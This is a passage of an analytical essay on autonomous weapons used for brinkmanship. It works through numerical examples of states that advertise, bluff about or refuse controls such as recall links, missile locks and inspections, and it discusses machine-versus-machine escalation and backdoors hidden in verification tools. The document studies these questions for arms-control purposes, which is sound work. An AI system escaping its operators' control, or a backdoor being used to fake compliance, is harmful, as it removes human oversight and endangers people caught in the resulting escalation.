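If keeping its ships at home does not make the rival safe, the rival may look for another way to remove the danger. Suppose the craft create a 2 per cent chance each month of a disaster in which the rival would lose 100, whether or not it sends its ships. Suppose also that the rival could destroy all twelve craft in a surprise attack, but with a 15 per cent chance that the attack would cause the same disaster. If the rival expects the craft to remain for nine months or more, it does better to attack now. The danger that was intended to make it cautious would then have given it a reason to start the fighting. The attack is also easier to justify at home and abroad because the craft have no crews.

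Autonomous weapons may encourage surprise attacks even when they work perfectly. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point to a combination of three features, without claiming that any one would change much by itself. The attacker risks none of its own soldiers, the weapons can be cheap enough to throw away, and large swarms are hard to defend against because they can attack from many directions at once. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms might threaten nuclear forces, for example by damaging missile launchers or the antennas that carry orders. An attacker might have little hope of disarming its enemy this way, but the possibility alone would make both sides more nervous.

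That nervousness can grow as each side reacts to the other's. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a forum summary of Schelling's book, describes two gunslingers who each expect to die if the other draws first. Each has to shoot as soon as she thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other suspects that she is. Two countries whose nuclear forces can survive an attack are calmer, since neither gains by striking first. A dozen small craft in open water are easy to destroy, so their owner's position is more like the gunslingers'. If it sees the rival's aircraft taking off, it has to decide quickly whether to use the craft before they are destroyed.

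### Two systems that escalate together

The rival may also respond with its own autonomous craft. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a severe crisis. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to evade or fire back when it detects signs of an attack. Sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, an abrupt turn or a simple malfunction could set off an exchange of fire. Neither side can rehearse this encounter, because neither has the other's software to practise against.

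Altmann and Sauer support their case with examples from commerce. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon were using programs that set prices in response to each other, and the programs raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. Stock exchanges face similar spirals and have automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices move too fast. Scharre reports that exchanges tripped more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015, but no comparable authority could suspend a battle between two navies.

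During the Cold War, people often prevented escalation. Altmann and Sauer recall false warnings of nuclear attack caused by sunlight on clouds and by a training tape accidentally loaded into a warning system. Each time, officers had at least several minutes to check, and they decided against escalating. Weapons that must react within a second leave no time for such checks.

The analogy with booksellers and stock traders is loose, because navies could program their own craft to withdraw after an exchange of fire. Altmann and Sauer also accept that this kind of spiral would not occur against an enemy without autonomous weapons. But brinkmanship requires the owner to have a reasonable idea of how much risk it is creating, and it loses that when both sides have autonomous weapons. It might learn from tests that its craft has a 10 per cent chance of firing on a crewed escort. But the chance of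 firing on another machine depends partly on the rival's software, which the rival can change overnight without telling anyone.

### An accident that looks like an order

When a craft fires, the rival has to decide whether somebody ordered it to. Leaders overestimate an adversary's discipline, according to Johnson, so they will probably often conclude that somebody did. He adds that people tend to attribute an isolated attack by one member of a hostile group to the whole group, and that anger and a desire for revenge can then drive the response. The owner will find it hard to prove that nobody ordered the attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that nobody can directly observe a weapon's degree of autonomy, and that it is difficult to signal that a software failure was an accident.

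The owner's earlier hints might make the rival less likely to conclude that an attack was ordered. Suppose the rival had thought there was a 3 per cent chance that the owner would order an attack on its escorts and a 1 per cent chance that a craft would attack them by mistake. After a missile hits, the rival should put the chance that the owner ordered the attack at 75 per cent. If it had believed the spokesman and put the chance of a mistake at 10 per cent, it should put the chance of an order at only about 23 per cent.

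The rival may not care much whether the owner ordered the attack. The owner knew its craft might fire without orders, said so publicly and left them at sea, hoping to benefit from the danger. That is at best reckless with other people's lives. If the rival's government accepted the lack of an order as an excuse, it would have to explain why to the families of the dead.

### Commanders and allies

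The owner's officers also have to work with these craft. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that "militaries want their systems to work", and that doubts about whether anyone can fully test AI in critical systems are already a major obstacle to its adoption in the American armed forces. A commander who does not trust the craft may keep them in port, or keep his own ships too far away for either to support the other.

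This distrust can persist after the fault is fixed. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", a period in which a technology performs better than its users believe. He cites a survey in which soldiers who needed air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Early accidents can also turn a bureaucracy against a whole technology. If a navy tolerates unreliable craft because they help it bargain, its officers might later refuse to use reliable ones.

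Allies have less to gain from the threat than the owner does. An ally whose tankers pass the reef bears some of the background risk but gets none of the fishing grounds. It may also have to decide whether a treaty obliges it to join a war that began with a software fault. Allies that lose confidence in the owner may acquire autonomous weapons of their own, as South Korea might in Leys's border scenario. Several more navies could then have autonomous craft near the reef, outside the owner's control.

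### When the risk might be bearable

All of these losses depend heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If the worst likely outcome is a few sunken ships, and each side loses 20 instead of 100, a 1 per cent yearly risk uses up the value of the reef in about 69 years instead of 11. Leys gives some reason to expect a milder outcome when machines collide with machines. In his scenario, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone and both governments send more uncrewed patrols, but neither has a dead pilot to avenge. He contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous.

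The smaller harm also weakens the threat. With D at 20, the rival is better off yielding only if the risk exceeds a third, so the craft would have to attack on more than one visit in three. Leys's comparison covers the loss of machines, but the craft at the reef threaten escorts with sailors on board.

An unreliable weapon might also give its owner a way out of a crisis. In another of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery near the border between Syria and Turkey shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, with several prominent politicians on board. Russia says it does not know why the battery fired but suspects the autonomous targeting system malfunctioned. Nobody can check this. Turkey demands military action from the United States, its NATO ally, and the American public supports Turkey. Washington does not want to fight Russia, and Leys argues that there is no one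 to retaliate against if no one is to blame. Washington can therefore treat the attack as a possible accident and propose international inspections of the system or the withdrawal of the batteries.

Leys adds that leaders might hold Russia responsible anyway and retaliate to protect their credibility. The excuse is most useful to governments that are already looking for a reason not to fight. It also weakens the threat at the reef, because if the rival will accept "it was a malfunction" after losing an escort, a missile from a craft is less likely to lead to war and the rival has less to fear from sailing. The proposed settlement would also remove the threat, because inspectors would examine the craft or the navy would have to bring them home.

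A state that is already losing has a better reason to accept the danger. Suppose it will lose 60 if it does nothing, and its enemy will gain the same amount. By the basic formula, the enemy yields if the risk of a disaster in which each side loses 100 is above 37.5 per cent. If the state creates a risk of 40 per cent, it loses nothing when the enemy yields and 76 on average when the enemy carries on. The threat is then worth making if the enemy is more than about 21 per cent likely to yield. For the owner in the earlier example, which could give up the reef without further loss, the figure was 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out background risk, so a losing state still has to convince its enemy that the danger will end if the enemy stops. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* also treats the effect of unintended escalation risk as depending on a state's strength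 and how much fear it inspires.

Horowitz similarly argues that the risks a nuclear power takes with AI depend mainly on its confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to trust its survival to software that might fail, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of an attack may find automation more tempting. Horowitz suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed, nuclear-armed submarines and bombers could follow from its weakness in conventional forces. By contrast, in 2016 the American general in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21, particularly for nuclear missions.

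Horowitz describes other influences besides confidence. Autocrats may take more risks because they distrust their own soldiers and want fewer people involved in a launch. Any government may take risks by mistake in the early years of a technology, when enthusiasm for it exceeds its performance. He regards the whole argument as a prediction that has yet to be tested, because states have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces.

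If he is right, the states most willing to field dangerous systems will be those that feel most vulnerable. But they are attracted by the systems' speed and endurance, and by not having to depend on unreliable subordinates. They might accept occasional failures to get these benefits, but they would still prefer a weapon that did not fail.

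## Convincing a rival that a weapon may escape control

Many of the drawbacks of an uncontrolled weapon arise only if the weapon really can escape control. The owner at the reef could avoid them by fitting its patrol craft with a reliable recall link, keeping the link secret, and having its spokesman keep telling reporters that the navy cannot guarantee how the craft will react. The rival would then be in no danger of an attack that nobody ordered, but it might still keep its escorts in port.

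### Why a state would rather bluff

The table compares the owner's average results under the usual stakes, in which the owner gains 10 if the rival yields and loses 100 in a war. Craft that can escape control create a 10 per cent risk of war if the rival sails. The rival is 80 per cent likely to yield if it thinks the craft may escape control, but only 10 per cent likely if it thinks the owner controls them.

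| | Rival thinks the craft may escape control | Rival thinks the owner controls the craft |
|---|---|---|
| Craft may escape control | +6 | −8 |
| Owner controls the craft | +8 | +1 |

The owner does better with craft it controls, whatever the rival believes. The escorts stay in port because of the rival's belief, and a real defect only adds the chance of a war. Background risk, which the table leaves out, would make the top row even worse. A navy does worst when its craft are unreliable but its rival believes they are reliable. This could easily happen if, as Johnson argues, leaders overestimate an adversary's discipline.

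Even if the owner is bluffing, a rival that believes the craft may attack at any time has a reason to destroy them first. The owner's captains and allies will also keep their distance unless somebody tells them the truth, and everyone who knows the truth could leak it.

### Why a rival may not believe it

A navy with excellent control of its weapons can claim poor control as easily as a navy with none. Schwartz and Horowitz see a similar difficulty with claims about automated nuclear launch. Political leaders are usually reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions, so a rival may doubt that they have given a computer control of nuclear weapons. Reading the program's source code would help the rival check, but a state is very unlikely to share it because an enemy might find a weakness. States also have an incentive to make the claim falsely if it brings an advantage.

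A claim to lack control is even harder to prove than a claim to have automated a launch. The owner can show that a recall link works by using it, but cannot easily show that no link exists. If the owner let the rival inspect a craft with no radio antenna, that craft might still respond to an underwater sound signal, and the owner's other craft might have antennas. Source code would also be weaker evidence of a lack of control than of an automated launch. An expert could search it for a rule such as "fire on any warship within five miles", but could not find the future mistakes of software that has learned from images by reading its code.

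The owner could instead let the rival watch a craft fire on a decoy without orders. This would be more persuasive, but the rival would also learn what confuses the software and could then use similar decoys to draw the craft away from the reef.

The rival can also watch how the owner behaves around its own weapons. If the owner's fishing boats pass the craft every morning, the rival's admirals will conclude that the owner trusts the software. Closing the fishing grounds would make the warning more believable, because a navy with good control has less reason to give up the catch. Such a navy might still close them as a bluff. In the example above, being believed raises the chance that the rival yields from 10 to 80 per cent, which is worth 7 to the owner, so a bluffing navy would still gain if the lost fish were worth less than that.

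### How much belief is enough

Schwartz and Horowitz answer that a claim can deter a target that only partly believes it. Their survey did not test this, but the earlier threshold indicates roughly when it would be true.

Let s be the chance, in the rival's view, that the spokesman is telling the truth, and r the risk of war from sailing if he is. If the craft pose no risk when he is lying, and staying at home is safe, the rival does better to yield when

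s × r > V/(V + D).

With the usual stakes, the right-hand side is 9.1 per cent. The rival therefore has to be about 91 per cent sure that the spokesman is telling the truth if r is 10 per cent, about 45 per cent sure if r is 20 per cent, and about 18 per cent sure if r is 50 per cent. A worse disaster also lowers the requirement. If D is 1,000 instead of 100, about 10 per cent confidence is enough even when r is only 10 per cent. Partial belief is therefore much more likely to be enough for nuclear weapons than for patrol craft. The owner of the craft could claim a larger risk, but the rival would have trouble believing that half of all visits lead to war, especially after a few had passed without incident.

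A rival will give less weight to a statement that could be a bluff. Suppose it thinks that one navy in ten would send out craft it could not control, and that every such navy would say so. If navies with good control of their craft never made the same statement, it would be conclusive. If they all made it, the rival would learn nothing and its confidence would stay at 10 per cent. With r at 20 per cent, the statement works only if fewer than about 13 per cent of the navies with good control would make it falsely. But as long as the statement works, every one of those navies has a reason to make it.

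Other evidence could make the claim more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz think recent advances in AI make automated launch technically plausible. A state that is losing a war may seem desperate enough to try it, and an autocrat who distrusts his officers may seem likely to prefer a machine. But the autocrat's distrust is weak evidence of poor control, since he would presumably choose the machine to control his weapons more firmly.

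Public statements can also help, because a leader who announces that a launch system is switched on stakes his reputation on it. If he is caught lying, others will be more suspicious of his next claim, while an honest claim may make later ones more believable. The spokesman at the reef risks very little, because he says only that the navy cannot guarantee how its craft will react. Even if they behave perfectly for ten years, nobody can prove that he lied, so his hint is easy to ignore.

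Schwartz and Horowitz add that states may learn the truth from human sources or intercepted communications. A rival might trust a stolen report of faulty software more than a press statement, because the owner seems to want the fault hidden. But a spy could also discover the recall link, or a listening station could record an officer using it.

An accident might be the most convincing evidence. Suppose the rival gives the spokesman's claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and then a craft fires on an empty barge. If such an incident is nine times as likely with craft that can escape control as with craft that cannot, the rival should now put the chance at 50 per cent. Failures of other AI systems are weaker evidence, but they make the claim less strange. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reported the ICRC's statement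 in November 2026 that AI systems were showing the potential to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The owner still has to persuade the rival that its own craft could do this. After an accident, it also has to decide whether to announce a repair, which would reassure the rival, or leave a known fault in place, which would look reckless.

### The 1995 advice to seem "out of control"

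The Strategic Advisory Group wrote *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995) for US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The paper warns against portraying the United States as too rational and cool-headed. It says it could be beneficial if some elements "may appear to be potentially 'out of control'", because this would create fear and doubt in an adversary's mind.

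Nukestrat's *SAG Study*, by the nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen, traces the paper to 1993, when General Butler, who then led the command, asked the group's policy subcommittee what would make a credible threat to a regional power. The subcommittee's chairman, Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories, presented the results in April 1995 as a baseline for the other subcommittees to build on. CBS News' *U.S. Keeps Cold War Theory Alive* later attributed the paper to Strategic Command, but a spokesman for the command told Government Executive (1998) that a contractor had prepared it. If either Kristensen or the spokesman is right, the paper was advice to the command and not a statement of American policy.

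The advice also had a limited purpose, because the subcommittee was considering how to deter countries other than the former Soviet Union from using weapons of mass destruction. Most of these countries could do far less damage to the United States than the Soviet Union could have, so the advisers, unlike Schelling, were not mainly concerned with a disaster that would ruin both sides.

The paper does not discuss AI, and the "elements" it mentions are probably people. Government Executive took them to be parts of the military. The advisers also recommended that the United States present itself as a country that might become "irrational and vindictive" if somebody attacked its vital interests. This is closer to the madman strategy than to a threat based on faulty weapons. They also wanted a full range of conventional and nuclear responses, "so that we can decide which to use based on the circumstances".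 They therefore wanted some elements to appear out of control while American leaders kept control of the response.

The advisers wanted the United States to be specific about what it was deterring and vague only about how it would respond. One of their examples was President George H. W. Bush's 1991 warning to Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons. When reporters asked whether the United States might respond with weapons of mass destruction, Bush refused to say. The advisers added that an adversary must always see a "door to salvation" if he changes course, and that fear should not paralyse him. Their threat thus includes an assurance that the adversary can still escape harm by changing course, which the owner of a truly uncontrolled weapon cannot give.

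The British American Security Information Council, an arms control group, obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act and published it in 1998. Any government the United States wanted to frighten could then read that American advisers thought it useful for the country to look partly out of control. The navy at the reef could be exposed in the same way, because its officers have to plan a bluff and their plans may leak.

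Kristensen also points out that in the month Robinson presented his work, the United States pledged not to threaten or use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Advisers' private recommendations may therefore differ from their government's public promises.

### A secret system and an advertised one

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, although a device cannot deter an enemy that has never heard of it. Soviet leaders may have hoped that rumours would reach Washington, or deterrence may not have been their main purpose. The second explanation fits Thompson's argument that Perimeter let a Soviet leader wait instead of launching on an ambiguous warning. That purpose required the Soviet leader, but not the Americans, to know about the system.

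Secrecy also helped protect Perimeter, because an enemy that knew where its bunker and sensors were could have tried to destroy them first. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that accounts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system. American planners in the 1980s would have had even less information. Perimeter is not an example of a state winning a dispute by advertising poor control.

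Russia has been more open about Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle designed to carry a nuclear weapon. Vladimir Putin spoke about it publicly in 2018, yet Horowitz reports that experts still disagree about whether it exists. Convincing a rival that a weapon might escape control should be harder than convincing it that the weapon exists. In the remarks Horowitz quotes, Putin also described the vehicle's "massive nuclear ordnance", not any difficulty in controlling it.

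### What governments say about human control

Recent official statements emphasise control. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). On other military uses of AI, the two leaders stressed only that countries should consider the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

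The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States, but not Russia, as countries that have committed to limiting AI and automation in nuclear command. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy covers military AI more broadly, and Horowitz sees it as the start of shared norms for responsible behaviour.

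Donald Trump and Xi went further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at least in the American account. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that the two governments still have to decide which actions count as major.

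Putin met Trump and Xi on the same day. According to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*, the three leaders affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to talks on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement commits Russia to a view about nuclear war but provides little information about Russia's control of military AI.

Promises of human control are as easy to make as the spokesman's hint, and a government with a secret automated launch system could make them too. They are therefore better evidence of how governments want to appear than of how they control their weapons. None of these statements suggests that a weapon might escape its owner's control, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not name a state that has advertised loose control over its AI. A deliberate hint might be hard to recognise, however, because a navy that mentioned a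 software fault to frighten its rival would sound much like one that was only reporting a fault.

A government that has promised human control would seem to contradict itself if it then advertised an uncontrollable weapon. But it could explain that the patrol craft carry no nuclear weapons and that a single missile might not count as a major military action. It could also say that it requires human control but that radio links sometimes fail.

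### The legal cost of advertising an uncontrollable weapon

The spokesman's hint could also create legal trouble for his government. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) makes the case for new, binding rules in addition to existing international humanitarian law. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating that law, including unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

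JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains that the ban on unpredictable weapons would apply when the operator cannot tell in advance what an attack will do, whether the weapon was designed that way or becomes unpredictable in use. This definition might well allow patrol craft that choose their routes at random but follow strict rules about when to fire, though it would probably rule out craft whose owner cannot guarantee how they will react to warships.

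If the ban became law, the spokesman would in effect be announcing that his navy had sent out illegal weapons. A bluffing navy could defend itself by showing investigators the secret recall link, but the rival would then learn that the craft had been under control. Even without a new treaty, if a craft sank a ferry, lawyers for the victims could quote the spokesman as evidence that the navy had known about the danger.

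Governments have not yet agreed to such a ban. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. The ICRC regretted that they had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

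Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Russia's procedural objections also forced several meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). According to ABC Color, Russia, the United States and Israel mainly objected to making the instrument binding. That is different from wanting weapons that nobody can control.

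For now, advertising an unpredictable weapon would break no treaty rule written specifically against such weapons, but it would give countries that want a ban a vivid example to use while the experts decide what to recommend. Other governments could also impose penalties. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that states could threaten economic sanctions against any country that, according to their intelligence, is building an automated nuclear launch system. If governments adopted a similar policy for uncontrollable conventional weapons, a navy that bluffed successfully could face sanctions for a defect its craft did not have.

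## Whether the threat is a reason to refuse shared control methods

The owner's reason to decline the neighbours' recall link depends on step 4 of the argument, that shared control methods destroy the danger or its appearance. That step applies to all control methods alike, but test programmes, missile locks and recall links affect a threat differently, and some would make the owner's threat work better.

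### Which threats survive better control

A navy that picks its patrol routes by tossing a coin can improve its control of the craft without making the patrols more predictable. An intruder may know that the craft has a working recall link and has passed every firing test, but he still won't know which channel it will take that night. Inspectors could reveal the route only if they learned the result of that night's toss, and they can check the recall link without it.

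Most control methods strengthen an automatic response by making it more dependable. If better sensors cut the yearly chance of a false alarm from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years drops from nearly 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only an abort command that still works after the trigger would weaken the threat, so a state that relies on automatic responses could accept nearly all of a common standard and ask for an exemption only from the clause requiring that command.

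A leader who wants to seem irrational could accept that clause too, since a recall link does not stop him from giving orders.

The only remaining case is a threat based on real loss of control, and some shared control methods would leave even that threat intact. Testing by itself doesn't reduce the danger. A navy can learn from a thousand trials how often its craft fire on the wrong ship, but the craft will keep doing so until somebody changes the software. An owner that practises brinkmanship needs those trials anyway, to know how much risk it is creating. A recall link does reduce the danger directly, if an officer notices the mistake in time and the signal gets through.

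### A lock that makes the threat work

With the usual stakes and a background risk of 2 per cent, a threat that creates a 10 per cent risk of war if the escorts sail does not deter them, because (r − b)D is only 8, while (1 − r)V is 9. The owner runs a risk of war without stopping the escorts.

Now suppose the navy puts a lock on the missiles that opens only while a foreign warship is within five miles of the reef. On ordinary days the craft can't fire at anything, so the background risk falls to zero. When the escorts arrive, the lock opens and the craft are as unreliable as before, so the risk if the rival defies the threat stays at 10 per cent. The rival now compares 10 with 9 and keeps its ships at home, so the control method has made a failing threat work.

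Software that always recognises ferries would not do the same. If a craft could attack a ferry whether or not the escorts sail, that danger is part of both risks. Better software would lower both by two points, to 8 per cent and zero. The rival would then compare 8 with 9.2 and still sail. The gap between the two risks would not change, and sailing would become slightly more attractive because it would be more likely to end peacefully.

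The table compares these methods with a recall link that works every time. The last column assumes that the owner has the same stakes as the rival and gets nothing if the escorts sail and no war follows.

| Method | Risk if defied | Background risk | Rival compares | Rival's choice | Owner's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 2% | 8 with 9 | Sails | −10 |
| Software that recognises ferries | 8% | 0% | 8 with 9.2 | Sails | −8 |
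| Lock that opens only for warships | 10% | 0% | 10 with 9 | Stays at home | +10 |
| Perfect recall link | 0% | 0% | 0 with 10 | Sails | 0 |

Every method in the table leaves the owner better off than having no method. The recall link ends the threat altogether, but the threat wasn't working, so the owner removes the danger without losing any deterrence.

The owner has more to lose once it has fitted the lock and its threat works. Suppose the neighbours now offer a recall link that succeeds half the time. The risk if defied falls to 5 per cent, so the rival compares 5 with 9.5 and sails. The owner's average result drops from +10 to −5, which gives it a real reason to refuse the link. An unreliable link is worse for the owner than a perfect one, because it reduces the danger enough to embolden the rival but still leaves a risk of war.

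An owner whose craft are more dangerous than its threat requires can accept some control and still deter its rival. If the risks are 20 per cent when the rival goes ahead and 2 per cent when it stays at home, the rival compares an added expected loss of 18 with an expected gain of 8. A method that lowers the risks to 12 and 1 per cent changes those figures to 11 and 8.8, so the rival still does better to stay at home. If the rival is 80 per cent likely to yield in both cases, the threat's average value to the owner rises from about 2.2 to about 4.7. In principle, the owner should accept control methods until the next one would make the threat fail, but to do so it would have to know the risk to within a few percentage points, which is hard with new software.

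The lock also has a weakness, because the rival may reason that a navy able to build a dependable lock could have built a recall link too, and that the navy probably controls the craft better than its spokesman admits.

### Private use and visible use

The analysis so far has assumed that the rival knows exactly what the risks are. Real admirals have to infer the risks from what the weapons' owner lets them see, and the four ways to share control methods differ in how much they reveal.

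Anyone can read a published design, so the owner could use one to fit a recall link while its spokesman still says that the navy can't guarantee anything. But publication may make him less believable. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that he is telling the truth, and that sailing carries a 20 per cent risk of war if he is. The average risk is 10 per cent, just above the 9.1 per cent threshold beyond which the rival stays in port. Then a research institute publishes plans for a cheap recall link, and the rival assumes that half the navies with loose craft will quietly install it. Its confidence in the spokesman falls to 25 per cent and the average risk to 5 per cent, so it sails. The owner would lose this deterrence whether or not it used the plans, so it gains nothing by refusing to read them.

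A state that receives the design for a control device can also decide whether to use it without telling the donor. Ben Bucknall and colleagues explain in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the United States could share basic designs for its coded nuclear locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s because both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. But a rival that supplied the design knows that the recipient has the means to control its craft. If the recipient's navy then says it "cannot" guarantee how they will behave, the rival is more likely to think it has chosen not to.

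Common standards are more awkward for the spokesman because his government has to endorse them openly, though they need not reveal any secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that states may find it easier to agree on protocols that specify outcomes and leave the methods to each state. At the reef, a standard might require only that a craft stop within two minutes of a recall order. The spokesman could still blame poor radio contact, but reporters would ask why the navy had sent the craft somewhere it could not meet a standard his government had endorsed.

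Verified use of shared control methods would weaken the threat most, though how much depends on what inspectors can establish. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with nuclear arms. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another that looked identical from the outside, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no comparable test that detects a harmful outcome before it happens. Researchers have methods for studying what goes on inside neural networks, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

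Inspectors at the dock could confirm that a patrol craft stops when ordered, but not that its software would correctly identify an escort that was jamming its sensors at dusk. Even after a successful inspection, the spokesman could truthfully say that the software makes mistakes and that jamming might block the link. The rival would then have to judge whether a craft could fire before anybody recalled it. Verification would make the craft look much less dangerous, but it would not remove all doubt about them, although step 4 of the argument assumes it would.

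A state might also cheat. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner in developing verification tools could hide a backdoor in them and use it to feign compliance. But the owner at the reef would gain little from this. If it passed inspection with a link it had secretly disabled, its craft would be dangerous while its rival believed they were safe, which was the worst of the four combinations in the earlier comparison of bluffing and real danger.

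### States that have more to lose from control

A state that is losing a war has a better reason to refuse shared control than the owner at the reef. In the earlier example, the state stood to lose 60 to its enemy and created a 40 per cent risk of a disaster in which each side would lose 100. If the enemy is 50 per cent likely to yield, the state loses 38 on average. If it accepts an inspected recall link that works every time, the enemy carries on safely and the state loses the full 60. Refusing the link therefore reduces the state's average loss by 22.

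But this state still needs some control methods. When the background risk reaches 4 per cent, the enemy's two options both come to 36, so it no longer has a reason to stop. The state should therefore still want the missile lock, even while it refuses the recall link. It also has to end the danger if the enemy does stop, so it would need its own recall link that the enemy didn't know about. The losing state's best policy may be to refuse the shared link and pretend that it can't recall its weapons.

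A conventionally weaker state is in a similar position before a war starts, because it lacks the ordinary means to make the rival's voyage dangerous enough to deter it. Its weakness may also make its warnings easier to believe. However, the rival is more likely to be able to destroy a weak state's craft in a first strike, so the state needs the danger to keep depending on what the rival does.

States that fear a strike on their leaders have a different objection. If only the president can unlock the weapons and the first missile kills him, the country can't fire back. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how faster conventional warfare could push governments towards launching on warning of an attack, or towards giving lower commanders launch authority in advance. A government with these plans might well turn down a coded lock from abroad. It fears that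 its weapons won't fire when they should, and weapons that fire without orders don't solve that problem. A lock that passes authority to a protected deputy would meet the objection, much as Perimeter was meant to pass it to officers in a bunker.

Any state that refuses a shared method must also consider what its rival will do. The five-step argument includes the fear that the owner's craft cause but omits the danger from the rival's. Suppose each navy has a fleet that creates a 2 per cent background risk of war. The owner can remove its own 2 per cent privately, but it needs a shared arrangement to remove the rival's. With 100 at stake, the owner loses about 2 on average because of the rival's fleet. An owner that expects to gain 10 from its threat can tolerate this loss. The loss is less tolerable if the threat is only 60 per cent likely to work and carries a 10 per cent risk, because the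 threat is then worth just 2 on average.

Governments usually negotiate standards years before they know who will be losing. That gives them a reason to sign now and keep the right to withdraw later. Withdrawal could serve as a threat, because a navy that expelled the inspectors during a crisis would show its rival that something had changed. The rival would learn more from this than from a hint to reporters, but could reasonably suspect that the recall links were still on board.

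### Other reasons to say no

A government might refuse a control method even if it does not want to frighten anyone. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks that can keep rivals from cooperating on AI safety. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information about other national technologies, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

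The last two matter most to a navy offered a foreign recall link. If the link contains a backdoor, the rival might be able to recall the craft and take the reef without firing a shot. Even an honest inspector could learn which frequencies the craft use and where their sensors are blind. The navy might also suspect the rival of writing the common standard to suit its own equipment. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have tended to use international standard-setting to advance their own interests.

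A government may also refuse a control method because it doesn't care enough about safety. CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, urges the United States to help its opponents keep control of their new technologies, because their accidents could become an American problem. Danzig expects other states' safety standards to be less ambitious and less well funded than American ones. Such a government might reject a method because it costs money or takes up officers' time. Danzig also writes that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". The owner at the reef hopes the risk of inadvertent harm will deter opponents, whereas Danzig treats loss of control as a side effect of the search for military superiority and thinks the United States should reduce it on both sides.

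According to Bucknall and colleagues, states' motives for accepting help include managing a danger that no country can handle alone, sharing the cost of expensive work, and reducing uncertainty that might lead to unintended escalation. A state that benefits from uncertainty about its weapons lacks the last motive, but it could still have the other two.

Nuclear cooperation provides a little evidence about what recipients want. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil nuclear safety and security, and was "eager to learn". A country like that may want the technical knowledge as much as the safety, which helps explain why donors worry about giving away too much. The American lock designs also show the value of earlier contact between specialists, which RAND says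 can be critical to later cooperation.

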